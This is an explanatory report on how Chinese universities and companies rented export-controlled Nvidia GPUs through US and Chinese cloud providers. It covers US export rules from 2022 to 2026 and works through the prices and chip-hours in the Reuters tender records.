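# Reported cases of Chinese entities renting advanced GPUs from US cloud providers

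## How can a company rent a chip that it is not allowed to buy?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Chinese companies and universities have still used some of these chips by renting time on them over the internet from American cloud providers. These providers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle, own large data centres and sell the use of the computers inside. Journalists have reported such rentals since 2023, ranging from a university account of about $28,000 to leases priced in billions of dollars. Until November 2026 US export rules generally did not restrict these rentals, because the rules mainly covered where a chip went and who received it, not who used it remotely.

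### What the customer rents

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw video game graphics. AI developers adopted them because the work of a neural network is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be done in parallel. The most important GPUs in the reported cases are the A100, H100 and B200, listed from oldest to newest, all from the American company Nvidia.

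Developers want thousands of these chips because training a large model takes so much computation. An H100 can do about a thousand trillion (10^15) operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but a large job in practice gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train, a size that leading developers passed some years ago, would need almost 800 years on one H100, or about a month on ten thousand of them wired together to exchange results quickly.

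A cloud customer rents remote access to chips that stay in the provider's data centres. The customer opens an account, chooses a region (a group of data centres in one place, such as northern Virginia or Tokyo) and picks a type of server, which for AI work typically holds eight GPUs. It then sends programs and data to the chips and downloads the results. Providers usually charge by the chip-hour, which is one chip used for one hour. A server of eight chips running for a day uses 192 chip-hours, which would cost $768 at an illustrative price of $4 each. Big customers usually reserve blocks of servers for months or years at a negotiated price.

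### The chips that need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first limits on 7 October 2022. They were based on a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS now expresses computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept their computing power but exchanged data more slowly, and sold those to China instead.

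A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, so the A800 and H800 became restricted chips too. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and set a presumption of denial for licences to ship such chips to China. It also added a headquarters test, under which a company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese wherever its office or data centre is.

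AWS and Azure both have regions inside China, but Chinese companies operate them. Beijing Sinnet runs AWS's Beijing region, Ningxia Western Cloud Data runs its Ningxia region, and 21Vianet runs Azure's regions. Accounts there are separate from accounts for the rest of the world, so a customer can't use a Beijing account to rent a server in Virginia. These regions offer no way around the export controls, because an H100 bound for a data centre in Beijing needs the same licence whether it is for AWS or a Chinese cloud provider. Chips that arrived before October 2022 could stay, so the law alone doesn't determine which chips each region has, but Chinese customers who want the newest hardware have had good reason to look abroad.

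### Why renting was generally lawful

The legal position dates from January 2009, when BIS (2009) told a company that selling computing capacity over the internet did not fall under the export rules, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A rented chip stays with its owner, so renting it out is not an export. BIS added that because the service was outside the rules, the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It reaffirmed its position in 2014. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concluded that before November 2026 US controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence.

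BIS knew about the gap. While it was preparing the October 2023 rule, a commenter cited the 2009 letter and warned that Chinese users could move their work to rented computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS answered that it was "also concerned", added no control, and asked the public what further regulation might be warranted. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advised against adding a control. It argued that the headquarters test had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad, and that few Chinese entities were likely to seek restricted chips from American providers while the difference between Chinese and foreign computing remained small. The second argument weakens as that difference grows. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000,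 seven times the A100's, and each new generation that China cannot import makes renting abroad more worthwhile.

Even "generally lawful" services were subject to conditions. In the 2009 letter, BIS warned that a provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Shipping controlled software or unpublished manuals to a customer could itself be an export, and Treasury sanctions might separately forbid serving some countries or people. BIS's Entity List names organisations that cannot receive specified US goods and technology without a licence. Its licence requirements apply to exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, so by the 2009 letter's reasoning a listed university could still rent chips.

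Conditions on individual licences could be stricter than the general rules. A January 2026 change to licence review required companies applying to export certain advanced chips to name any remote users in China or with a Chinese parent, and required the recipient of the chips to screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The government has also changed its account of the legal status of earlier deployments. It made new claims about them when it issued the November 2026 rule, which requires licences for chips in data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies large amounts of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes those claims as "significant but contestable". A provider that relied on the 2009 letter therefore had good grounds for doing so, though perhaps no guarantee that it was acting legally.

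### Owning chips abroad, and why renting was easier

A Chinese company could in principle have avoided the cloud providers by setting up a subsidiary in, say, Singapore and buying its own servers there. The headquarters test of November 2023 closed that option to anyone without a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration made the test part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger scheme of worldwide licensing. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and for about a year exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied.

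BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that anyone sending restricted chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence, at any destination outside the United States. (The formal category is Macau plus "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under US arms embargo that includes China.) Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026) explains that the requirement covers first exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), issued on 17 June, added that it also covers complete servers and other products containing the chips.

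Under the guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, pointed out that BIS neither defined such an operator nor indicated when the notice might come. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia could therefore keep running its existing H100s, but it had no assurance of how long that would last and could not count on adding more.

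A Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary could use 1,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, by buying or renting them. If it buys the servers, the seller needs a licence because the ultimate parent is in Shanghai. It gets the same computing if an American provider buys the servers, installs them in the same building and rents them all to the subsidiary. The headquarters test does not apply to this arrangement because the recipient of the chips is American, and before November 2026 the subsidiary's use of them was not an export. This difference existed before the May guidance, but the guidance made renting more attractive by removing the doubt that had made buying look possible.

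A customer that rents chips cannot resell them or move them to China, and it depends on a foreign company that can end the contract or be pressured to do so. For the US government, these limits are advantages of a rental over a sale, but they shrink as the contract grows. A customer that rents a whole hall of servers for five years has nearly everything an owner has, except the right to move the servers elsewhere.

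### Three routes to a rented chip

A Chinese company can rent chips in the United States directly from an American provider. For example, a game studio in Shanghai could open an account, choose the Virginia region and train a model there from its own office. The chips stay in the United States, and the data going in and out belongs to the studio. This is close to the situation in the 2009 letter, in which BIS found that a provider does not become the exporter when a customer takes its results abroad. The provider knows, or can easily find out, who the customer is.

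**A Chinese company can contract directly for chips in a third country.** The Johor rental is an example. This involves an export, because the provider ships the servers from the United States or Taiwan to Malaysia, and the provider must hold any licence that shipment requires. But the servers go to the provider's own data centre, and the Chinese customer becomes involved only afterwards, as a user. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the purpose was to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

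A company can rent the chip through an intermediary, which buys a cloud account or service and resells it to the final user. Shenzhen University, for example, paid the Chinese firm Yunda Technology 200,000 yuan ($27,996) for an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 servers. Reuters found the deal in a tender document, a public notice of what a Chinese public body wants to buy or from whom. VOA published the 2024 Reuters article as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. When an account is resold, the provider may see only the reseller's name. The export rules did not require providers to ask about nationality, so providers had no duty under those rules to identify the final user either.

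The routes can overlap. A company using an intermediary's account may be renting servers in Oregon or Singapore, and tender documents often do not record which. Even a report that names the reseller and the chip may not show where the chip was or whether the provider knew who was using it.

### Renting chips and buying answers

Press reports often lump chip rental together with access to a finished AI model, which is a different product. With model access, the customer sends text to a model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, gets text back, and pays by the token, a fragment of text that in English averages about three-quarters of a word. The provider decides which chips to use, and the customer cannot use them to train a model of its own design or run unrelated software. A customer who rents the server can do both, and can also run an openly published model privately.

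Reuters reported that Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure. That is roughly 30 million English words of input and output. Reuters also reported that an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. That is 4,000 restricted chips, or 96,000 chip-hours per day of use, which is enough to train a substantial model. The token purchase can't be converted to chip-hours from the token count alone, because the conversion depends on the model and how efficiently the provider runs it.

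A provider renting out servers had to consider the export rules and its own terms of service. For a finished model, the developer's policy on which countries may have access also matters, and which policy applies can depend on the seller. OpenAI told Reuters that it does not support its own services in China, but that Azure's version operates under Microsoft's policies. Sichuan University's 40 million tokens are therefore evidence about Chinese access to American models and should not be counted as rented chips.

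## What did the first reports, in 2023, find, and how did Washington react?

On 8 March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies were renting A100s they could no longer buy. Analysts in Washington began to discuss a "cloud loophole", although most of the suppliers in the article were Chinese companies and the evidence for an American one was weak.

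### The Financial Times report of March 2023

The main case was iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice-recognition company that has been on the Entity List since 2019. Two employees with direct knowledge said it was renting A100s, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. Employees also told the newspaper that renting was expensive but workable, and that a long rental was practically the same as owning the chips, according to *Media*, a summary on the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. iFlytek did not respond to the newspaper's questions. How many chips it rented, and from whom, remains unknown.

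Later accounts often pair iFlytek with SenseTime, a facial-recognition company that the US added to the Entity List at the same time. But SenseTime's case should not be counted as a rental. Three senior employees said the company had used intermediaries to buy banned American components, and ForkLog specifies that the intermediaries were subsidiaries missing from the US blacklist. SenseTime replied that it strictly complied with trade laws.

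*Restricted Chips Slip Through*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, has the most detail on who was renting chips out.

| Supplier | American or Chinese | What it supplied | Who told the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Galaxy, Shanghai | Chinese | Eight A100s for $10 an hour | Not stated |
| Unnamed provider, Shenzhen | Chinese | A100s; many customers came through shell companies | One of its executives |
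| Unnamed company | American | An offer of A100 access to Chinese firms | One of its employees |
| iFlytek's supplier | Unidentified, probably Chinese | A100s | Two iFlytek employees |

The evidence that iFlytek's supplier was Chinese is circumstantial. A person close to iFlytek said the US controls had encouraged the spread of state-backed computing centres that could collect Nvidia chips and rent them to blacklisted companies. An official in Zhejiang province confirmed that local authorities and companies were building such centres. The consultancy Trivium China, in *Hidden in the cloud* (2023), took the whole article to be about state-backed cloud providers. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* that the article offered no evidence of a provider outside China.

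The American company's employee said its lawyers believed that the export controls did not limit cloud computing. BIS's 2009 letter supports that reading. But the only evidence is one anonymous person's description of an offer by an unnamed company, with no customer identified. TechRadar still titled its summary *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech*.

The report gave only one price, $10 an hour for eight A100s from AI-Galaxy, a company founded by former employees of Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud business. That is $1.25 per chip-hour, or about $11,000 for one chip running all year. An A100 sold for roughly that much, so a customer planning to use the chips for several years would have done better to buy them if it could. TechRadar reported that AI-Galaxy charged 86% of AWS's price but didn't specify which AWS price it meant. That implies about $11.60 an hour for eight A100s,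 which fits AWS's discounted rate for a three-year commitment. AWS customers who paid by the hour without a commitment were charged nearly three times as much.

AI-Galaxy rented out chips it had bought before the ban. The rentals involved no American cloud provider and no new export, so a rule aimed at Amazon or Microsoft would not have affected them.

### Advice from outside the government

A Commerce Department spokesperson told the Financial Times that BIS "vigorously investigates potential violations of export controls" but does not discuss specific allegations, according to Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services*. The rentals may not have violated the controls, and the policy question was whether to extend the controls to cover them.

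The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, set out four options in *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*:

- wait and see whether the problem grew;
- require a licence to serve some or all foreign customers;
- ban Chinese access to restricted chips through any cloud under US jurisdiction;
- require a licence for particular uses, such as facial recognition.

It described licences tied to the customer as the most practical, because BIS already worked that way, but predicted that listed companies would keep changing their names. Licences tied to use would be the narrowest and the hardest to run, because they depend on customers being honest about what they are doing.

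CSET was more doubtful. The only relevant power it saw in the existing rules was BIS's authority to restrict what "US persons" do in support of a foreign activity. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone located in the United States. Foreign competitors could escape such a control by keeping Americans off their China sales teams, so most of the burden would fall on American companies. And because providers did not have to check where their customers were, BIS could punish a provider only if it showed afterwards that the provider had known. CSET advised against a general control on cloud services to China, and said any such control would need customer-identification rules to work.

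### A licensing plan, and then a question

On 4 July 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Biden administration was preparing to limit Chinese companies' use of American clouds. Providers such as AWS and Microsoft would probably have to ask the government's permission before selling Chinese customers services that use advanced AI chips, according to Chan (2023), in *Biden administration reportedly plans to curb Chinese companies' access*, and the agency account in TechCentral's *US is poised to restrict China's access to cloud services* (2023). The newspaper's sources, unnamed people familiar with the situation, expected the rule within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *US to restrict sale of AI cloud services to Chinese companies* (2023). Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is known to have replied publicly.

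Unlike the March report, this one was about American providers throughout. It concerned a policy and did not identify a particular Chinese customer. Emily Weinstein, a researcher at CSET, told the newspaper that a Chinese company could rent A100s from any cloud provider and that this was "totally legal". According to CSET's *U.S. Looks to Restrict China's Access to Cloud Computing*, she suggested a narrower measure that would stop American providers from serving users tied to China's military, security or intelligence services.

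BIS's next big chip rule, released in October 2023, did not include the licence requirement. The law firm Covington pointed out in *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) that the rule placed no restrictions on cloud providers; BIS only asked for comments.

BIS's question was also narrower than the plan reported in the newspaper. It asked what to do about customers who use rented computers to develop large "dual-use" AI models, meaning models with both civilian and military uses. It suggested that the number of parameters or the amount of training computation or data might identify the models of concern. It also asked providers whether they could comply with new rules and how they would tell whether a customer was building such a model.

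A cloud company knows how many servers a customer rents and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer is running on them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly for privacy, though they have the technical means.

CSET's reply again advised against a control. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, objected on different grounds. It supported the government's aims but argued that other regulations already covered the subject or soon would, and that overlapping rules would hurt American companies abroad (SIIA, 2024). Within weeks, the Commerce Department published another rule.

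### The January 2024 proposal

The new proposal began with an order President Trump issued on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It directed the department to write "know your customer" rules for cloud providers, as the law firm Wiley explained in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021). The concern then was foreign hackers, who could rent American servers, attack from them and disappear. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added requirements for reports on the training of large models and checks on foreign resellers. The department combined the two orders' requirements in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024.

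Under the proposal, an American provider would have had to collect at least the following from every customer:

- name and address;
- the means and source of payment;
- email addresses and telephone numbers;
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account.

The provider would also have had to verify a foreign customer's identity well enough to form "a reasonable belief" about who it was. The check would have covered beneficial owners, meaning people who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. The provider would have had to specify in its procedures when it would refuse or close an account if the check failed. It would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify to the department every year that its procedures were up to date.

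Resellers had to do the same. An American reseller counted as a provider, and a foreign one needed its own identification programme. If the foreign reseller failed to run one, the provider had to end the relationship within 30 days. This could have mattered in a case like Shenzhen University's, in which the Chinese firm Yunda Technology supplied the AWS account. If Yunda held that account with AWS itself, it would have had to establish that the university was the user, and AWS would have had to make sure that Yunda did so.

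Separately, a provider would have had 15 days to tell the department if it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer's deal could result in training a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and its ultimate owner, and given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. A foreign reseller would have reported to the provider, which would have passed the report on.

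The department left the technical definition of such a model for later. Biden's order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations. A threshold that high would have covered very large training runs but almost none of the rentals in the early press reports. For example, the 4,000 A100s that an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought would have needed more than six years to reach it at 40% of their peak speed.

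Identifying a customer would not by itself have stopped the rental either. A provider that discovered its customer was iFlytek would have had to record this, but could have kept renting to it. The department also proposed a power to bar or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or countries, for up to a year unless renewed. That power would have covered malicious cyber activity, not the use of a restricted chip alone.

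### What the industry objected to

Much of the argument had already taken place in 2021, when the department asked for views on Trump's order and received 21 comments, which the 2024 proposal summarises. Most commenters worried about the cost. Some thought the rules would fail because competent hackers would get past an identity check, and others warned that foreign customers would move to non-American clouds if Washington could cut off their accounts. Providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method, but beyond that there was no standard list and practice varied a good deal.

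The department made several concessions. It let each provider design its own checks, dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, and offered exemptions to companies with good programmes for preventing abuse. It also agreed not to count American providers' foreign subsidiaries as American providers. Commenters had argued, perhaps correctly, that including subsidiaries would exceed the president's order. But excluding them left a large gap in the coverage of Chinese rentals, because a Chinese company might sign its contract with a provider's subsidiary in Singapore, and the proposal's main duties would not have applied directly to that subsidiary.

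### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In*. This removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers check their customers. The reseller instruction was the part most relevant to university accounts bought through intermediaries. The revocation did not affect the basic duty to identify foreign customers, because that came from Trump's 2021 order.

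It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has formally withdrawn the proposal or still intends to finish it. The proposal does not seem to have taken effect by the spring of 2026. In May 2026, Tan called the cloud "largely unregulated" and said new legislation would introduce checks on buyers and end users.

Tan suspects that the inaction was partly deliberate. Chinese use of American clouds could give US intelligence agencies a view of Chinese AI work, earned money for American companies, and left Washington with a threat that it could carry out only once. Tan infers this motive from the inaction itself, which the practical problems that CSET described in 2023 would also explain.

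Tan was referring to the Remote Access Security Act, which would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access. BIS could then require licences for cloud services and punish providers in the United States or abroad that ignored the requirement. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026, the House had passed a revised version. Without such a law, Tan wrote, BIS could still attach conditions to licences for chips going to foreign data centres, but it had few tools for dealing with a Chinese customer renting chips in Virginia.

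## What did the Chinese tender documents show?

Most of the evidence in 2023 came from anonymous employees. For the next big investigation, *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) of the news agency Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases. They found that at least 11 state-linked entities had sought restricted American technology through the cloud. Four of these entities named AWS, and Reuters reported that all four went through Chinese intermediaries.

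The figure of 11 includes some buyers that wanted chips and others that wanted a finished AI model. One says it dropped its purchase, and five named no American provider. Only two cases link restricted chips to a named American provider, at a combined cost of about $40,000.

### What a tender can prove

Chinese public bodies usually publish a request before buying something, describing the goods or service and often giving a budget. A request proves only that the body wanted to buy. For example, the China Coal Research Institute asked for four A100 servers in June 2024, but Reuters could not find out whether it got them.

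The body later publishes an award notice, which names the winning supplier and normally gives the price. This is much better evidence because a supplier has now agreed to deliver, though deals can still collapse and suppliers sometimes substitute one product for another. The databases rarely record payments, although some notices, such as Shenzhen University's, report money as already spent.

Tenders can't show whether anyone used the chips. Only the provider's logs can show whether anyone signed in, which chips the account used and for how many hours. A tender may also leave out where the servers are and who owns them.

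The databases also underrepresent private companies. Universities, institutes and state companies publish tenders, but a private company such as ByteDance can sign a contract for thousands of chips without publishing anything. The 11 cases are only those that Reuters found, so they can't show how common such purchases were.

### The 11 entities

Alongside its article, Reuters published a table of the 11 buyers. It lists those that named AWS first, then those that named Microsoft's Azure, then those that named no American provider. None named Google or Oracle.

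| Entity | Date | Sum (yuan) | Supplier | What it sought | Did it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | March 2024 | 200,000 | Yunda Technology | AWS account with A100 and H100 servers | Yes, according to the tender |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | August 2023 | 85,000 | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology | AWS account with access to A100 clusters | Yes, but AWS denies that it used restricted chips |
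| Zhejiang Lab | April 2024 | 184,000 (planned) | Not given | AWS computing services | No, according to the lab |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | April 2024 | 600,000 | Not given | Overseas AWS account for using Claude 3 | Yes, according to the tender |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | May 2023 | Not given | Not given | Azure OpenAI accounts | Unknown |
| Sichuan University | April–May 2024 | Not given | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | 40 million Azure OpenAI tokens | Yes, according to the tender |
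| Suzhou Institute of Advanced Research, University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) | March–April 2024 | Not given | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Awarded |
| Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) | April 2024 | 196,000 | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology | Four months on a server with eight A100s | Yes, according to Reuters |
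| Tsinghua University | November 2023 | Almost 500,000 (planned) | Beijing Parallel Technology | Ten or more servers with eight A100s each | Awarded |
| China Coal Research Institute | June 2024 | Not given | Not given | Four A100 servers | Unknown |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) | Not given | Not given | Inner Mongolia Tongfang Exploration Technology | Three-year cloud account with A100s | Awarded |

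Reuters converted the sums at about 7.14 yuan to the dollar, so the largest in the table, 600,000 yuan for Claude, comes to $84,000.

### The buyers that named Amazon or Microsoft

The National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA made that largest purchase, an AWS account, to use Claude 3 rather than to rent chips. The centre helps Chinese companies with electronic design automation, the software that engineers use to design chips. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not allow customers in China to use Claude, so if the centre's staff used the model from there, they broke Anthropic's terms.

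The two Azure cases are also about models. Changan, a state-owned car maker, was looking for a Microsoft-authorised retailer to set up accounts and build OpenAI's technology into its systems. Sichuan University wanted 40 million tokens for a generative AI platform. The tokens were probably cheap. At GPT-4 Turbo's spring 2024 prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, they would have cost between $400 and $1,200.

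Zhejiang Lab, a state-run institute, sought computing power from AWS to develop a language model called GeoGPT because, according to its tender, Alibaba's cloud could not supply enough. A spokesperson told Reuters that the lab had not gone through with the purchase but did not explain why or how the lab had met its needs, according to VOA. Reuters could not establish whether the purchase had gone ahead. Reuters' list mentions no particular chip in this tender, though a lab training a language model would probably have wanted restricted ones.

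Shenzhen University's tender is the clearest case. It gives a price, names two restricted chips and an intermediary, Yunda, and records the money as spent. It does not specify the project, and Reuters does not give the number of chips or hours, or the location of the servers. Neither the university nor Yunda responded to Reuters. The Taipei Times printed the story with Chinese names and identified the intermediary as Chengdu Yunda Technology, although Reuters' English text gives no city.

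### The college and the 4,000 chips

Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College, a vocational college, paid 85,000 yuan for its AWS account. Under the tender, the college would get access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s, according to Reuters. Renting all of them would have given it as many chips as the USTC institute wanted.

The number almost certainly comes from Amazon's description of its own system. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 P4d Instances* (2020), which introduced the company's A100 servers, says they run in clusters "providing more than 4,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs". AWS's *Deploy a P4d EC2 UltraCluster* (2020), a tutorial from the following month, gives the same figure for each cluster. Customers can use thousands of the chips or a few servers, and they pay only for what they use. So a college with an account could have rented a single server in such a cluster, or none.

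The price also rules out renting the whole cluster. AWS charged $32.77 an hour for a server with eight A100s, according to *Analysis of Distributed Deep Learning in the Cloud* (2022). Four thousand chips would require 500 of those servers, at a total of about $16,400 an hour. The college's 85,000 yuan was worth about $11,900, enough for 44 minutes.

An AWS spokesperson told Reuters that "the vast majority of this small tender pertained to skills training" and that the college used no restricted chips in the very small part for cloud services. The tender's stated purpose, to keep up with cloud technology and improve the teaching of it, supports the point about training.

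The tender and AWS's denial can both be true, because the tender describes what the account made available and the denial concerns what the college ran on it. AWS is in a position to know what the college ran, but it also has an interest in the answer, and Reuters reports no usage records that support the denial. Still, a small training contract at a vocational college probably involved little or no serious computing, so the case is weak evidence that AWS rented restricted chips to a Chinese customer.

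The denial also suggests that AWS could trace the college's account, even though the college had bought it through Xiamen Hanwei. Reuters reports no similar denial about Shenzhen University. According to VOA, AWS also told Reuters that it complies with the law and that Anthropic's licence agreement bars customers from using Claude in China.

### What $28,000 buys

How much computing Shenzhen University got for its $27,996 depends on the price of an H100 at the time. Vantage's *p5.48xlarge*, a price-tracking page, lists AWS's server with eight H100s at $98.32 an hour. The page is undated, but two other sources suggest that this was the price in early 2024:

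- The Next Platform's *H100 GPU Instance Pricing On AWS*, an analysis from the servers' launch in 2023, put three years of on-demand use at $2.58 million, or about $98 an hour.
- AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025) cut the on-demand price by 44% from June 2025. Taking 44% off $98.32 gives about $55.06, and *AquiLLM* (2026), a study that checked providers' prices in September 2026, found $55.04.

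At $98.32 an hour, $27,996 pays for 285 hours on one eight-chip server, which is just under twelve days, or about 2,280 chip-hours. The university could not have rented a single chip for longer instead, because AWS offered H100s only in servers of eight.

The account also covered A100s, which were cheaper. Spending everything on those would have given the university one eight-chip server for about 36 days, or about 6,800 chip-hours. These figures assume that all the money went on chips at list price. Yunda presumably kept a margin and storage costs extra, which would reduce the hours. A discount would increase them, but large discounts require long commitments. The Next Platform put the price of a three-year reservation of one H100 server at $1.13 million, about 40 times what the university spent.

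Twelve days on one server is enough for a research group to fine-tune an openly published model (adapt it to a task with further training) or run many experiments. But at 40% of peak speed, 2,280 H100 chip-hours come to about 3.3 × 10^21 operations, roughly one three-thousandth of what a 10^25-operation model needs.

### The five that named no American provider

The request from USTC's institute is by far the largest on the list. Unlike the Fujian college's figure, the 4,000 chips are the quantity the buyer wanted to rent. Reuters gives neither a price nor a duration, so the size of the deal is hard to judge from the number of chips. At AWS's list price, 500 servers would cost about $393,000 for a day and $144 million for a year.

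Reuters could not identify the cloud provider in this case. Judging by its name, the winning supplier appears to be a company that operates a computing centre in Hefei, where USTC has its main campus. The simplest guess is that the institute rented Chinese-owned servers in Hefei, though the supplier could have bought the service elsewhere.

SUSTech's purchase gives a better clue to who owned the chips, because Reuters reports both the price and the duration. The university paid 196,000 yuan, about $27,400, for four months on a server with eight A100s. If it had the server around the clock, it got some 23,400 chip-hours at $1.17 each. AWS's on-demand price was $4.10 per chip-hour, so the same four months would have cost about $96,000. Even at AWS's discounted rate for a three-year commitment, an intermediary would have paid AWS more for the server than it received from SUSTech.

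The price is close to the $1.25 per chip-hour that AI-Galaxy, the Shanghai company in the Financial Times report, was charging in 2023, so the supplier appears to be a Chinese company renting out chips in China. This inference rests on one price, and a supplier with an unusual discount or spare capacity abroad could also have offered it.

For its money, SUSTech got about ten times as many H100 or A100 hours as Shenzhen University could have bought from AWS on H100s, and more than three times as many as it could have bought on A100s. Price alone would not have led a Chinese university to choose AWS. It might have wanted H100s, which were newer and probably harder to find in China, or a few days of use without a long contract. Reuters does not report Shenzhen University's reasons.

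Tsinghua's request also fits the Chinese price better than AWS's. At SUSTech's rate, half a million yuan would have rented ten servers for about a month, compared with nine days at AWS's list price. Tsinghua awarded the contract to Beijing Parallel Technology, a Chinese company that sells computing services. Neither the university nor the company responded to Reuters.

CNKI, which runs China's largest academic database, has long been part of the Tongfang group. Its winning supplier, Inner Mongolia Tongfang Exploration Technology, appears from its name to be a related company. The supplier therefore looks more like an in-house intermediary than an independent cloud company, but this doesn't show whose A100s the account used. The coal institute's request is even less clear. Reuters classed it as a cloud request but wrote that the institute wanted to "purchase" four servers, which could also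 mean buying the machines.

Reuters established that these five wanted American-designed chips and that at least four had found a supplier, but not that any of them rented from an American company. If the suppliers owned the servers and kept them in China, these are the same kind of case as AI-Galaxy's rentals.

### What later investigations added

In September 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation into how Amazon, IBM, Dell and others had helped build China's surveillance state. The version in Fortune (2025) mentions a 2022 social media post in which Nvidia said two Chinese surveillance companies, Watrix and GEOAI, used its chips to train AI patrol drones and systems for identifying people. A supplier's publicity can show who used a chip and for what, which a tender cannot, but this post does not show that either company rented the chips.

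In October 2025, the Associated Press published a second investigation, by Garance Burke, Dake Kang and Byron Tau, which Fortune also carried. It found that administrations of both parties had helped American companies sell servers, cloud services and biometric systems that Chinese police agencies use, according to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China’s growing surveillance network, report shows*. Sanctioned Chinese companies could still rent American cloud capacity. The possible customers therefore include police suppliers as well as universities, but this describes what the law allowed and doesn't document a particular chip rental.

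The best new evidence on rentals came in November 2026 from another Reuters review, carried in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Reuters examined 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that universities and institutes were buying restricted chips, or renting access to them, from Chinese suppliers. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which is on the Entity List, had signed five rental contracts that year.

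The university's cybersecurity school awarded two of the contracts in January, for seven months on servers with eight H200s each. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The contracts cost 441,700 and 441,000 yuan and specified that the work was fine-tuning AI models and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Other contracts covered eight A100s and eight A800s. In April another of the university's institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing on at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluid flow.

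If each January contract was for one server running continuously, the university paid about $1.60 per chip-hour. AWS was charging $6.88 per chip-hour for the older H100 in September 2026, according to *AquiLLM*. As with SUSTech, the low price suggests that the suppliers were not reselling an American cloud service at or near its list price. Reuters found little in the records about where the chips came from.

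The university also bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan. Renting eight for seven months had cost it roughly as much as buying one. The purchase price may have included other equipment, but the comparison helps explain why a university with a time-limited project would rent.

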